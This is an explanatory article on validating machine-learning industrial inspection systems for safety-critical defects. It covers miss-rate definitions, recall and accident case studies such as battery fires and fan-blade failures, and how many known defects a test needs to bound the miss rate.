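# Validating Machine Learning Inspection Systems Where a Missed Defect Can Be Catastrophic

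## What an inspection system decides, and what counts as a miss

Industrial inspection means checking parts, on a production line or in service, to find those that do not meet their specification. Inspectors use camera images to find surface defects and X-ray, ultrasonic or thermal images to find hidden ones. In many plants a person still makes the final check by eye, but factories, railways, airlines and power plants increasingly let a machine learning model make the first decision, and sometimes the only one. Engineers fit such a model to example images instead of writing its rules by hand.

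For most products a wrong inspection decision costs money, but for a few it can kill someone. For example, a metal particle tens of microns across, sealed inside a lithium-ion cell, can short the cell and start a fire (Attia, Moch and Herring, 2025, *Challenges and opportunities for high-quality battery production at scale*). Validating an inspection system for such a product means gathering evidence of how often it passes parts it should have stopped. This evidence is hard to get because dangerous defects are rare, which leaves few to test on, and because production keeps changing, so last year's test results may not apply to this year's parts.

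### From part to decision

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a system that Bosch runs in series production in India to inspect the needles of car fuel injectors. A motorised fixture turns each needle through a full circle in 18 steps of 20 degrees. At each step, one camera photographs the seat, the end that carries the sealing line, and another photographs the shaft, giving 36 images per needle. One model outlines suspected defects in the seat images and gives each outline a confidence score. In testing, the developers discarded every outline that scored below 0.50. A second model labels each shaft image good or bad, and the system rejects the needle if at least three are bad.

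The surviving seat outlines then go through ten fixed rules, which Bosch took from its existing quality standards. A mark no larger than 8 by 8 pixels does not count. In most of the seat's lower part, a mark of up to 28 by 28 pixels is acceptable, but one image can have no more than five acceptable marks. The needle fails if anything remains in any view after the rules are applied.

Most inspection systems share a basic structure. A sensor images the part, a model turns the image into a score, and the system compares the score with a reject threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system flags the part as defective; otherwise the part passes. A defective part can pass for several reasons: the defect may not show in the images, the model may score it low, the threshold may be too high, or a later rule may discard a correct detection.

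All this assumes that somebody has decided what "defective" means, since a surface irregularity isn't necessarily a defect. Industry grades defects by severity. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading*, asked competitors to sort defects into four industry grades, from "Acceptable" to "Gross NG" (NG for "no good"). The US military specification *MIL-PRF-11264F* counts any departure from requirements as a defect, and uses "critical" chiefly for defects considered hazardous to people on the basis of experience and judgement. A system's miss rate for critical defects can be very different from its miss rate for all defects, and only the rate for critical defects bears on safety.

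The reference labels also contain errors. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025), the system missed 6 of 96 defective sensors, but it also flagged several parts that human inspectors had labelled good and that turned out to have faint defects. Such disagreements reveal labelling errors, but a defect that both the inspector and the model overlook is never counted, so a miss rate measured against human labels will tend to be too low.

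### Two kinds of model

A supervised inspection model learns from images that people have labelled good or defective, and it can often classify a defect as well as detect it. An unsupervised model, usually called an anomaly detector, learns only from images of good parts, and its score measures how far a new part differs from them.

Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, use both kinds in a system that inspects the printing on Philips electric shavers. Their anomaly detector has three neural networks. A "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network on good parts, and a third network captures the overall structure of the image. The student's output differs from the teacher's on an unfamiliar smudge, and the size of the difference contributes to the anomaly score. The team fitted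 the detector to 50 images of good shavers. A supervised model then names the defect on only the units the detector flags.

Factories are pushed towards the second kind of model because defects are rare. For example, a factory that makes 10 million parts a year, of which 1 in 100,000 is defective, would produce 100 defective parts a year. If these fall into eight or ten types, some types will turn up only a few times, and somebody has to find and label each part before a model can learn from it. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, list further obstacles. Earlier checks on the line often remove bad parts before they reach the new system, some defects can be found only by destroying the part in a laboratory, and defects that engineers make on purpose may not resemble natural ones.

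The same researchers compared 14 detection methods on simulated data to see how many labelled faults are needed before the labels improve detection. With fewer than about 20 faulty examples, methods fitted only to good data did best. At around 30 to 50, methods that used the labels improved sharply. Adding more good examples made little difference in most cases. The data were low-dimensional measurements, so the exact crossover may differ for images, but a factory that sees a given defect three times a year clearly has too few examples to reach it.

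Anomaly detection still requires real defects. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, a study involving Los Alamos National Laboratory, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) fitted 19 anomaly detectors to images of good metal parts under three colour profiles. They then had to use between 10 and 20 known defects per profile to choose each threshold. Performance was also erratic. One detector scored 0.86 on the first profile and 0.17 on the second, on a scale where 1 means no missed defects or false alarms. The second profile's test set had only 10 defective images, so each one shifts the measured miss rate by ten percentage points. Some of the difference between the scores may therefore be noise, but a factory choosing a detector would face the same noise.

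A detector can represent only the kinds of variation present in its training images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that if a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied during training, the system will not recognize it as new. *Anomalous Samples for Few-Shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports gains from adding even one real defective image, because that image captures something that good images alone may not reveal.

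### Rates, and why accuracy is the wrong one

A **miss** is a defective item that the system passes as good, and the **miss rate** is the share of defective items that it passes. Machine learning papers usually report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, so 98% recall means a 2% miss rate. A **false reject** is a good item that the system flags as defective. **Prevalence** is the share of items reaching inspection that are defective. In the illustrative factory, it is 1 in 100,000.

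People look first at accuracy, the share of all items that the system decides correctly. The table shows the accuracy of three ways of inspecting the factory's yearly output, using error rates invented for the example.

| Inspection | Misses among 100 defective parts | False rejects among 9,999,900 good parts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every part unexamined | 100 | 0 | 99.999% |
| Model with a high reject threshold | 10 | about 10,000 | 99.9% |
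| Same model with a lower threshold | 2 | about 100,000 | 99.0% |

Accuracy ranks the three in exactly the wrong order. Because so few parts are defective, missed defects barely change accuracy, which mostly reflects false rejects. The same effect appears in real tests, even when defects are much more common. When Krishnaraj and Chopade switched off their acceptance rules, the Bosch models caught all 104 defective needles in a test of 380 but classified only 58.2% of the needles correctly. Passing all 380 without inspecting them would have scored 72.6%.

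The last two rows of the table differ only in the threshold. Good and defective parts produce overlapping scores, since a harmless scratch can look worse than a hairline crack. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more defective parts but also flags more good ones. Wheat and colleagues simulate a case in which a threshold that rejects 5% of good items misses 1.69% of faulty ones. Raising the threshold until false rejects drop to 1.42% increases the miss rate to 5%. To reduce both errors, the factory needs better images or a better model.

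A factory that cares mostly about misses might be tempted to set the threshold very low and accept the rest. The price depends on prevalence. Write π for prevalence, m for the miss rate and f for the false-reject rate, meaning the share of good items flagged. The share of all items that the system flags is then

p = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f.

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) gives this formula in terms of recall and reports a first-stage screener that caught all 20 defective frames in a set of 249 but also flagged 113 of the 229 good ones. At that prevalence of 8%, 85% of the frames it sent on for a second look were false alarms. Prevalence in the illustrative factory is about 8,000 times lower. With a 2% miss rate and a 1% false-reject rate, the system flags about 100,100 parts a year, of which 98 are defective. Anyone rechecking them will handle roughly a thousand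 good parts for each bad one, and Wheat and colleagues warn that a high rate of false alarms erodes trust in the system.

The right threshold therefore depends on what the production line does with flagged parts and how bad a miss would be, so it is specific to that line. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) advises resetting it on independent lots that represent real production before deployment.

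### Per image, per defect, per part, per shipment

"Miss rate" can refer to several different counts, and confusing them can make a system look far better or far worse than it is.

The miss rate for the Bosch needles differs widely depending on whether it is counted per defect or per needle. On a separate set of seat images, the defect-outlining model found 501 of 1,347 marked defects, a miss rate of 63% per defect per image. Counted per needle, the whole system missed none of 104. Krishnaraj and Chopade attribute the difference to the 18 views, since glare on polished metal can hide a defect at one angle and reveal it at the next, and one good detection is enough to reject the part.

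That is probably most of the explanation. However, the 18 views share the same lamp and model, and a defect that is faint from one side may be faint or out of sight from most others, so multiplying the miss rates per image does not give the rate per part. If the views failed independently, a defect with a 63% chance of being missed in each would escape all of them about twice in 10,000 tries. Some catches may also have been accidental. Without the acceptance rules, the system rejected 57.6% of good needles, and a system that flags that many parts for harmless marks will stop some defective ones for the wrong reason and have them counted as catches. The full rules cut false rejects to 10.9% and still missed none of the 104, which is better evidence because it leaves less room for accidental catches.

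Researchers have begun to report results both per image and per part. *MATCH* (2026), a method for inspecting objects from several angles, scores each image separately and then scores each object using all its images together. The count per part is the one that matters for safety, because the customer receives a part. It also determines how much evidence a test provides, so 36 pictures of the same bad needle provide evidence about only one defective part.

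An **escape** is a defective item that leaves the process because no inspection step stopped it, so a miss becomes an escape only if every later check fails too. The **escape rate** is the number of escapes divided by all items shipped, which is roughly prevalence times miss rate. Aviation rules use "escape" in much the same way. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires aircraft manufacturers to have procedures for "quality escapes", and the FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 21-43A* (2015), adds that these procedures should correct whatever weakness in the quality system let the part out.

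The escape rate depends on both how well a factory makes parts and how well it inspects them, so a low rate does not by itself show that inspection works. If the illustrative factory has a single inspection step with a 2% miss rate, two defective parts escape each year, or 0.2 per million shipped. With no inspection at all, the rate would still be only 10 per million, which many people would find reassuring. If a worn tool raises prevalence tenfold for a year, 20 defective parts escape, even though the inspection system has not changed.

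Small escape rates matter when a factory makes millions of cells and each product contains many of them. Attia and colleagues put the output of one large battery factory at six million cells a day, so one escape per million cells would mean six escapes a day. A car's battery pack holds hundreds or thousands of cells. If each pack held 1,000, about one pack in a thousand would contain a defective cell at that rate.

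### When a miss is catastrophic

A miss is catastrophic when no later check will stop the part, the defect gives no warning before the part fails, and the failure does severe harm. Most misses are less serious, such as a paint bubble that leads a customer to complain.

Factories already score two of these conditions in failure mode and effects analysis, a worksheet method for ranking what could go wrong in a process. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* reserves its top severity scores for failures that affect safety, and assigns the worst detection score, 10, where no known control can find the failure. The detection score depends largely on the layout of the line. Wheat and colleagues contrast a system whose passed parts go on to a second inspection with one whose passed parts leave the plant directly. The same model with the same miss rate is a convenience in the first plant,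 but in the second it is the last check before a defective part ships.

Battery cells can fail without warning because many of their defects are what Attia and colleagues call latent. A latent defect is present from the start but gives no electrical sign until it develops into a failure such as an internal short. Electrical tests at the end of the line can therefore pass a defective cell, and monitoring in the vehicle may detect nothing until the short has grown.

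Designers can sometimes ensure that a missed defect won't be catastrophic. In NASA's approach to spacecraft parts, Parker, Koshti and colleagues explain, each inspection method has a standard flaw size, meant to be the largest flaw that most qualified inspectors might miss. Engineers assume that a flaw of that size is present, in the worst place and orientation, and calculate whether the part will still last its service life. The design therefore allows for missed flaws below that size. The danger lies in missing a larger flaw, and in parts such as battery cells, where a defect tens of microns across can be enough to cause a short.

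For parts with no such margin, safety depends on the miss rate, which nobody can calculate from the model's code. The National Academies conclude that formal mathematical verification does not scale to large neural networks, so the miss rate has to be estimated by testing a limited sample. Bosch's 104 catches out of 104 are a good result, but a system with a true miss rate of 2% would get the same score about one time in eight. Manufacturers, regulators and passengers therefore need to know the upper limit on the miss rate that the evidence supports, the confidence in that limit (how often the method that produced it gives a correct one), and the parts, defects and imaging conditions it covers.

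## How dangerous defects got past inspection: recalls and accident investigations

A miss rate doesn't show why an inspection system passes defective parts. The reason matters because a better model would prevent some misses but not others. Recall filings and accident reports are the best public record of the reasons. In the United States, a carmaker that decides its cars have a safety defect files a report, including a dated account of how the defect was discovered, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. After a serious aircraft incident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates and publishes its own finding on the cause.

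A recall report is the manufacturer's own account, often filed before engineers have found the cause. Every investigation starts from a failure, such as a fire or a broken engine. Investigators do not count the defects that inspection caught, or the missed ones that have done no harm so far, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from these cases.

They can show where in the process a miss arose, though, and the places differ a good deal.

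| Where the miss arose | Case | Who or what made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection covered the step that caused the defect | Volkswagen ID.4 battery cells | Nobody |
| The image contained the defect, but nobody recognised it | The same cells, in X-ray scans after the fires | People |
| Inspectors saw an indication and explained it away | Pratt & Whitney PW4000 fan blades | People, helped by software that marked suspect spots |
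| A test recorded an odd value, and the part still passed | Nissan Leaf batteries | Apparently a fixed limit |
| A check from an earlier recall passed the part | Chevrolet Bolt and Jeep plug-in hybrid batteries | Diagnostic software |

No learned model appears in the official account of any of these cases. Ford uses learned models to inspect its cars, and in 2026 it admitted it was disappointed with its automated quality systems, but it has not disclosed how often they miss defects.

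### Volkswagen: a shifted electrode

The battery cells in the Volkswagen ID.4 are stacks of thin, alternating positive and negative electrodes (cathodes and anodes). In some cells from SK Battery America's plant in Georgia, electrodes had shifted out of line, which can lead to a fire. According to Volkswagen's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V836* (2025), the company learned of a first "thermal event", the industry's term for overheating or fire, in January 2024, and of four more by August 2025. Two of the five cars were on fast chargers, two were parked and one was on the road.

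In June 2025 the supplier examined battery modules from three of the first four cars by computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays, and found no cause. Engineers then looked elsewhere in the car, found no cause there, and went back to the battery. In late September the supplier took other damaged modules apart and saw the shifted electrodes. It could then recognise the shifted cathode in the earlier scans.

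These CT scans were taken during failure analysis of burnt modules, so they don't show how well CT works as a production inspection, where the cells are intact and presumably easier to read. Still, the people reading the scans knew the modules had burned and had every reason to look carefully, and they did not recognise the shift until they had seen it in a teardown. A model fitted to scans of good stacks might have detected the shift without a teardown, but on burnt modules it would also have flagged all the fire damage.

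The episode also shows how hindsight can mislead. After a failure, an engineer who goes back through stored images can often find the defect. This proves that the image was good enough to reveal the defect, but not that any inspector, human or machine, would have rejected the part at the time.

The defect probably escaped at first because no inspection covered the stacking step, where the electrodes shifted. The public record shows no check on that step before late January 2025, when SK Battery America installed cameras to watch for anomalies there. The last recalled car dates from September 2024. Volkswagen cited the cameras when explaining how production had corrected the fault, and its account includes no earlier check on stacking.

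A test of an inspection model cannot reveal a gap like this, because the test covers only what the model inspects. Suppose that a share u of a factory's dangerous defects never comes before any inspection, and that inspection misses a share m of the rest. The overall miss rate is then

u + (1 − u)m.

If inspection covers 90% of dangerous defects and misses 2% of those, 11.8% get through. Even a perfect model would let 10% through. If a validation report gives only the 2% miss rate, its readers can't tell that inspection doesn't cover the other 10% of defects.

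The gap also made it harder to determine which cars to recall. The supplier used production records to identify the modules with shifted electrodes, and Volkswagen decided on a recall in late November 2025. Two weeks later the supplier reported more of these modules, which added 318 cars to the recall, for a total of 629. The first search had therefore identified fewer than half of the recalled cars.

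### Pratt & Whitney: two blades and a re-review

Pratt & Whitney's PW4000 engine with the 112-inch fan, which powers some Boeing 777s, has hollow titanium fan blades. Fatigue cracks can start on the inside walls, where nobody can see them. Around 2005 the company developed thermal acoustic imaging to find such cracks. Technicians coat the blade with a heat-radiating paint and attach transducers that shake it at high frequency. The faces of a crack rub together and warm up, and a thermal camera records the warm spot. A computer amplifies the image and marks temperature patterns, and an inspector interprets them.

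On 13 February 2018, a blade broke off in the right engine of United Airlines flight 1175 as it neared Honolulu. The crew landed safely. NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* describes two earlier inspections of the blade. The thermal image from March 2010 shows a small indication where the crack began, and the one from July 2015 shows a larger indication in the same area. Both times, inspectors attributed the indication to a flaw in the paint (the 2015 record has the note "paint") and passed the blade.

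Comparing the two images might have shown whether the indication was a paint flaw. Each inspection starts with fresh paint, so a paint flaw is unlikely to reappear larger in the same place five years later. An inspector or model that judges each image separately can't use that clue.

The NTSB found that the probable cause lay in how Pratt & Whitney had organised the work. In 2018, after inspecting more than 9,000 blades, the company still classed thermal acoustic imaging as a "new and emerging technology". Under industry practice, this meant it did not have to set up a formal training programme or certify its inspectors. The two inspectors had each received about 40 hours of on-the-job training, whereas certification in ultrasonic inspection takes 40 hours of classes and 1,600 hours of practice. The company once offered a course on thermal acoustic imaging, but kept both men out of it so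 that they could work through a backlog of blades.

Afternoon sun through the room's large windows left ghost images that made the inspectors' job harder, as did workers who came in from the shop floor to cool off in summer. When an inspector rejected a blade, it went to an engineer, and the inspector never learned whether it was really cracked. An inspector who sees many false warm spots, and never learns which of the others were real, will find it easy to blame a warm spot on a flaw in the paint.

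After the 2018 failure, Pratt & Whitney reviewed the thermal records of all 9,606 blades of this type that it had inspected. It also revised its inspection procedure, adding more detailed examples of indications to accept and to reject. The review included April 2016 images of a blade in another United 777. The reviewers agreed with the original inspector, and the blade stayed in service.

On 20 February 2021 that blade broke off about five minutes after United flight 328 left Denver. The engine caught fire, and pieces of its casing fell across about 40 acres of Broomfield, Colorado, including a public park. No one was hurt. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the software had marked two faint indications in 2016, very close to where the crack began. The inspector classed them as extraneous, probably caused by camera noise or loose grit inside the blade. The procedure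 at the time required either stripping and repainting the blade for a second inspection or sending the images to a team review. NTSB found no evidence that either happened.

The crack was probably already a little over 1.6 mm long when the inspector passed the blade. From the fracture surface, NTSB reports about 3,150 flight cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight) of steady growth as the crack advanced from 1.6 mm to 5.1 mm from its origin, and the blade broke 2,979 cycles after its overhaul. NTSB judged that the two indications were likely associated with the crack.

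The best-documented result of the re-review is that it passed a cracked blade. It cannot have found many others, because the NTSB counted only seven confirmed cracked blades identified by thermal imaging in all the years before late 2021, including any the re-review found. The reviewers had a recent failure in mind and better reference examples than the original inspectors, but they were looking at the same faint marks and could attribute them to the same harmless causes. Reviewing the same images again is worth much less than inspecting the blades with a second method.

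From October 2021, Pratt & Whitney also required ultrasonic inspection, which can detect cracks too small for thermal imaging to reveal. By January 2023 these inspections had found nine more blades that were confirmed to be cracked. That makes 20 known cracked blades, including seven found by thermal imaging, one found by eye and three that broke off entirely in flight.

Thermal imaging found seven of the 20, but that doesn't mean it misses 65% of cracks. Some of the cracks that ultrasound found were probably too small for thermal imaging to detect, some may have started after the blade's last thermal inspection, and nobody knows how many cracked blades are still undiscovered. Finding out whether a blade is cracked can mean destroying it. Ultrasound had produced indications in 102 blades, and Pratt & Whitney had cut up the 15 most likely to be cracked and found cracks in nine. Nobody has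 confirmed whether the other 87 are cracked.

The interval between thermal inspections fell from 6,500 cycles to 1,000, and ultrasonic inspections now follow every 275 cycles. If a crack takes about 3,150 cycles to grow from 1.6 mm to 5.1 mm, as this one did, there would be about three thermal inspections and eleven ultrasonic inspections in that time. The NTSB expects this to provide several opportunities to catch a crack in time. That is reasonable, but the opportunities are not independent, since two successive inspections of the flight 1175 blade ended in the same wrong explanation.

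In both cases a person overruled a visible indication. The NTSB's description of the software gives no sign that it learned from examples, so the cases do not show how a learned model would have performed. The image did contain some signal, but it is unknown whether any method could have distinguished it from grit at that strength.

The case is more informative about the data such a model would have needed. Suppose Pratt & Whitney had trained a model on its archive in 2016, using the inspectors' decisions as labels. The 2010 and 2015 images of the flight 1175 blade would have been labeled as good, and the model would have learned to pass similar marks. Its developers would have had thousands of accepted blades but only a handful of confirmed cracks, far short of the 30 to 50 faulty examples at which Wheat and colleagues saw labels begin to help. A test against the same archive would have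 counted the model as correct when it repeated the inspectors' mistake.

### Nissan: a reading that nobody acted on

The fault in the 2026 Nissan Leaf arose at the plant of its battery supplier, AESC. After a cathode is cut to shape, the sheet can tear if it is out of line and touches the equipment on its way to the next production step. A torn edge can fold over inside the finished cell and cause a short circuit. Nissan's *Defect Information Report* (2026) covers 51 cars from the second half of 2025. One burned in Japan in February 2026, and Nissan received a report of a second fire, in the United States, about two weeks later. Both cars were parked, switched off and not charging.

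The supplier ends its production line with a charge-discharge check, which measures electrical capacity. After the fires, it reviewed the stored results, found batteries with outlying electrical characteristics, and gave Nissan their serial numbers. It has since revised the check to detect changes in those characteristics.

Nissan has not published the readings or the limits. Since the batteries shipped, either the readings were within the limits or the supplier applied no limit to the abnormal measurement. These cells evidently gave an electrical sign at the factory, although Attia and colleagues describe latent defects as giving none until they develop into a failure.

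The data that the first car transmitted also contained a sign. Nissan reviewed the data and found one battery module outside the expected range. The driver would have had no way to know, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V188* (2026) lists no warning.

Nissan mentions no learned model, and the check was probably a fixed rule applied to a measurement. Learned inspection can have the same problem, because a badly placed reject threshold can pass a part that the model scored as unusual. Moving the threshold may fix this without a new model or sensor, and sometimes without new data.

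The defect may have been easy for Nissan's supplier to catch, but the filing does not establish this. The supplier searched its records after two fires, when it knew what kind of fault to look for, and Nissan has not reported how many sound batteries a tighter limit would have rejected. Nissan estimates that all 51 cars have the suspect condition because manufacturing records indicate that each has at least one cell with potentially suspect cathode material, which is weaker evidence than finding a torn cathode in each car.

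The stored readings did help afterwards. Nissan could match every battery to a car and decided on the recall five weeks after the first fire, while Volkswagen took 22 months from its first report. Some of the difference is luck, since a teardown or a scan can be inconclusive. But a factory that keeps the measurements for every part it passes can search them again once it knows what to look for.

### Chevrolet and Jeep: checks that came with a recall

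A recall can include its own inspection. If a carmaker believes that only a small share of its batteries are defective, it can save a lot of money by finding and replacing only those. This second inspection can miss defects, just as the factory inspection did.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-560* (2021) describes General Motors' attempt to find and replace bad battery modules in the Chevrolet Bolt. From late April 2021, dealers ran diagnostic procedures on the cars and installed software to detect later changes in the battery and warn the owner. In July, GM learned of two alleged fires in cars that had already received this remedy. A preliminary examination pointed to the battery as the likely source of the first. GM could not inspect the second car, so the cause of that fire is unknown. NHTSA's *GM Issues New Recall, Safety Instructions for 2017-19 Chevrolet Bolt Vehicles* (2021)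 reports a third fire, in a car that had received an earlier interim remedy.

On 21 July, engineers from GM and its cell supplier LG identified the root cause as two rare manufacturing defects in the same cell. GM had designed its diagnostic before it knew this. GM estimated that about 500 of the 50,413 recalled cars (1%) were defective, and changed the remedy to replacing battery modules.

Sound inspection software can still miss defects if it is installed incorrectly. In 2024 GM recalled 72 Bolts because diagnostic software from a later recall might have been installed incorrectly and could therefore fail to detect defective modules, according to Justia's *Chevrolet Bolt EV 2021* (2024). A validation study of the software would not have caught an installation error.

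Chrysler first recalled its Jeep plug-in hybrids in November 2023. That recall covered 32,125 Jeep Wranglers, according to *High Voltage Battery Module/Pack* (2025) by Samsung SDI, which makes the cells. Chrysler's remedy was new software for the car. By July 2024 it had reports of three fires in cars with that software, and it concluded that the software was ineffective at detecting certain abnormalities in the battery. It recalled 154,032 cars and offered revised software, with a new battery where needed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V720*, 2025).

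By October 2025 Chrysler knew of nine fires in cars with the revised software and again reached the same conclusion. It also knew of ten fires in cars with cells from outside the recalled range. The third recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V741* (2025), covers 320,068 cars, and Chrysler raised its estimate of the share with the defect from 1% to 5%. The remedy is again software, followed by a new battery if needed.

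Chrysler learned from car fires that its software missed defects. A trial on a small fleet would probably not have revealed this earlier. Nine fires among 154,032 cars is about one per 17,000, and at that rate a trial with 2,000 cars over the same period would have had no fires about nine times in ten. The rate among updated cars was somewhat higher, since some owners won't have had the update, but a trial without fires would still have been weak evidence that the software worked. A more direct test is to run the software on packs known to contain damaged cells and count how many it flags.

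Samsung SDI's best explanation in both later recalls was damage to the separator, the thin layer between cathode and anode, "combined with other complex interactions" inside the cell. Audi, which had its own recall over Samsung SDI batteries, decided in April 2024 to collect 50 batteries from cars in use. The two companies took them apart and analysed them, but by January 2025 they still did not fully understand the cause.

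Neither carmaker identified the method its software uses in its filing, and the software monitors batteries rather than inspecting images, so the fires are not evidence against learned models in particular. They are relevant to any detector released before its developers understand the defect. Those developers cannot be sure that their test examples resemble the products that will fail, so a good test result may not predict how well the detector will work in use.

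### Ford: learned models, but no miss rates

In June 2026 Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, admitted that the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Brian Solis' *Ford Values Human Expertise Over Machines* quotes the remark from Bloomberg. Over the previous three years Ford had hired about 350 veteran engineers, some former employees and others from its suppliers. They train junior staff, reprogram AI tools and run weekly design reviews.

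Ford is also keeping its AI-powered cameras. Motor1 reports that it has 900, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports more than 1,000 in 33 plants. One Ford system uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line, and alerts the operator to a problem before the component moves on.

Ford has not published miss rates, nor has it disclosed how many bad connections its cameras inspected or how many of those they passed. Its admission concerns automated quality systems in general, and much of the returning engineers' work happens before a part reaches the factory. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers. His criticism seems to be about design knowledge and training data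 at least as much as about cameras missing defects.

Politis' *Ford Brings Back Veteran Human Engineers After AI Quality Systems Underdeliver* went further, tying Ford's reliance on AI to the worst recall record in the American car industry. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* also links the AI systems to 94 recalls. The OECD page's automatic labels for individual news stories about the announcement are inconsistent, classing some as an incident in which AI did harm and others as background.

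Ford's recall count doesn't show whether its inspection cameras work, because a recall may come from a faulty design that every car shares. A camera that checks whether a hose is connected will correctly pass a badly designed hose as long as it is connected. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of initial quality, and it credits both its people and its AI. That improvement doesn't show that the cameras now work either, because a survey of initial quality would not register a defect that takes two years to start a fire.

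Ford's case is thus the only one here that certainly involves machine learning inspection, and it has the least evidence about missed defects. Ford could get that evidence by sending assemblies with known defects past its cameras and counting how many go undetected.

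## How many known defects a test needs to bound the miss rate

Suppose a factory runs n parts with known defects through its inspection system, and the system catches all of them. As with Bosch's needles, the true miss rate may still be above zero, but the factory can calculate how high it could be before a perfect score becomes implausible.

If the true miss rate is p, the system catches any one defect with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent, meaning that one result does not change the chances of the next, it catches all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The engineer chooses the limit p that the test should demonstrate, and makes n large enough that

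(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

The test needs enough known defects, n, that a system with a miss rate of p or higher has at most a 5% chance of catching them all. If the system does catch them all, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below p, the upper confidence bound. For a limit of 1%, n must be at least 299, because a system that misses exactly 1% of defects still has a slightly more than 5% chance of catching 298 in a row.

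The **rule of three** approximates the bound as 3/n after n catches and no misses. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. In Bosch's test, where all 104 defective needles were caught, the bound is 2.9% by the rule and 2.8% exactly.

The 95% confidence level applies to the test method, not to any particular system that passes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains it as a limit on how often a system worse than the bound would pass every test. If a supplier sold only systems that miss just over 1% of defects, about one in twenty would pass the 299-defect test, and every one that passed would have a miss rate above the 1% bound.

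When the system misses k of the n defects, engineers use the Clopper-Pearson interval, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. Its upper end is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer misses falls to a chosen level, here 5%:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i defects out of n. With k = 0 this is the zero-miss formula again. The table shows how many defects a test needs for 95% confidence.

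| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The laser power-meter system missed 6 of 96 defective sensors, so its measured miss rate is 6%, but the upper bound is 12%. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is a 97.5% bound. If a test catches all 299 defects, that upper end is 1.2%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 1%.

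The illustrative factory produces 100 defective parts a year, so a miss rate of 1% means one escape a year on average. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 defects, or three years' supply. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 30 years' supply.

A zero-miss test can also fail good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, fails the 299-defect test about one time in four. To pass 95% of the time, a system would have to miss only about 1 defect in 5,800. If the factory instead tests 473 defects and allows one miss, the 0.1% system passes 92% of the time, and a pass still gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below the limit. The factory has to choose that plan before it sees any results.

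### What the calculation assumes

The test defects must be a random sample of the defects the system will encounter. Suppose 90% of a factory's defects are scratches, which the system always catches, and 10% are hairline cracks, of which it misses 30%. Its true miss rate is 3%. If the engineers collect 299 scratches because scratches are easy to find, the system is certain to pass. With a random sample of 299 defects, it would pass about once in 9,000 tries.

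This bias is likely because most test sets consist of parts that somebody has already caught, and their defects are probably easier to see than the ones that got through. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider it infeasible to measure a false-negative rate on data that covers every real situation, and recommend looking for difficult cases instead. In their two case studies, on recognising stop signs and railway track, measured performance fell once they added such cases. Adding difficult cases is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting miss rate no longer estimates the rate in production.

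Engineers can correct for this if they know how common each kind of defect is. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how to do this for simulated vehicles and drones with importance sampling. Testers oversample the dangerous conditions, then weight each result by how often that condition occurs in normal operation. Suppose a factory tests 150 cracks and 150 scratches, and the system misses six cracks and no scratches. The raw miss rate is 2%. If only 5% of the factory's defects are cracks, the weighted estimate is 0.05 × 4%, or 0.2%. But if a worn tool raises the share of cracks to half, the miss rate rises to 2%.

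Even with a random sample, the bound applies only to the average over all defects. A system with a miss rate below 1% could still miss every defect of a type that makes up 1 in 200 defects. If that type causes fires, the engineers need a separate test with 299 examples of it.

The trials must also be independent, so repeated images of one crack don't count as separate cracks. Suppose a team photographs ten cracked parts 30 times each, and the system flags all 300 images. Treating these as 300 trials gives a bound of 1% on the miss rate. But if the system always flags or misses all 30 images of a crack together, the team has run only ten trials, and the bound is 26%. Defects in different parts can also share a cause. For example, 300 battery cathodes torn by one misaligned machine on one shift may look so alike that they are closer to one trial than to 300.

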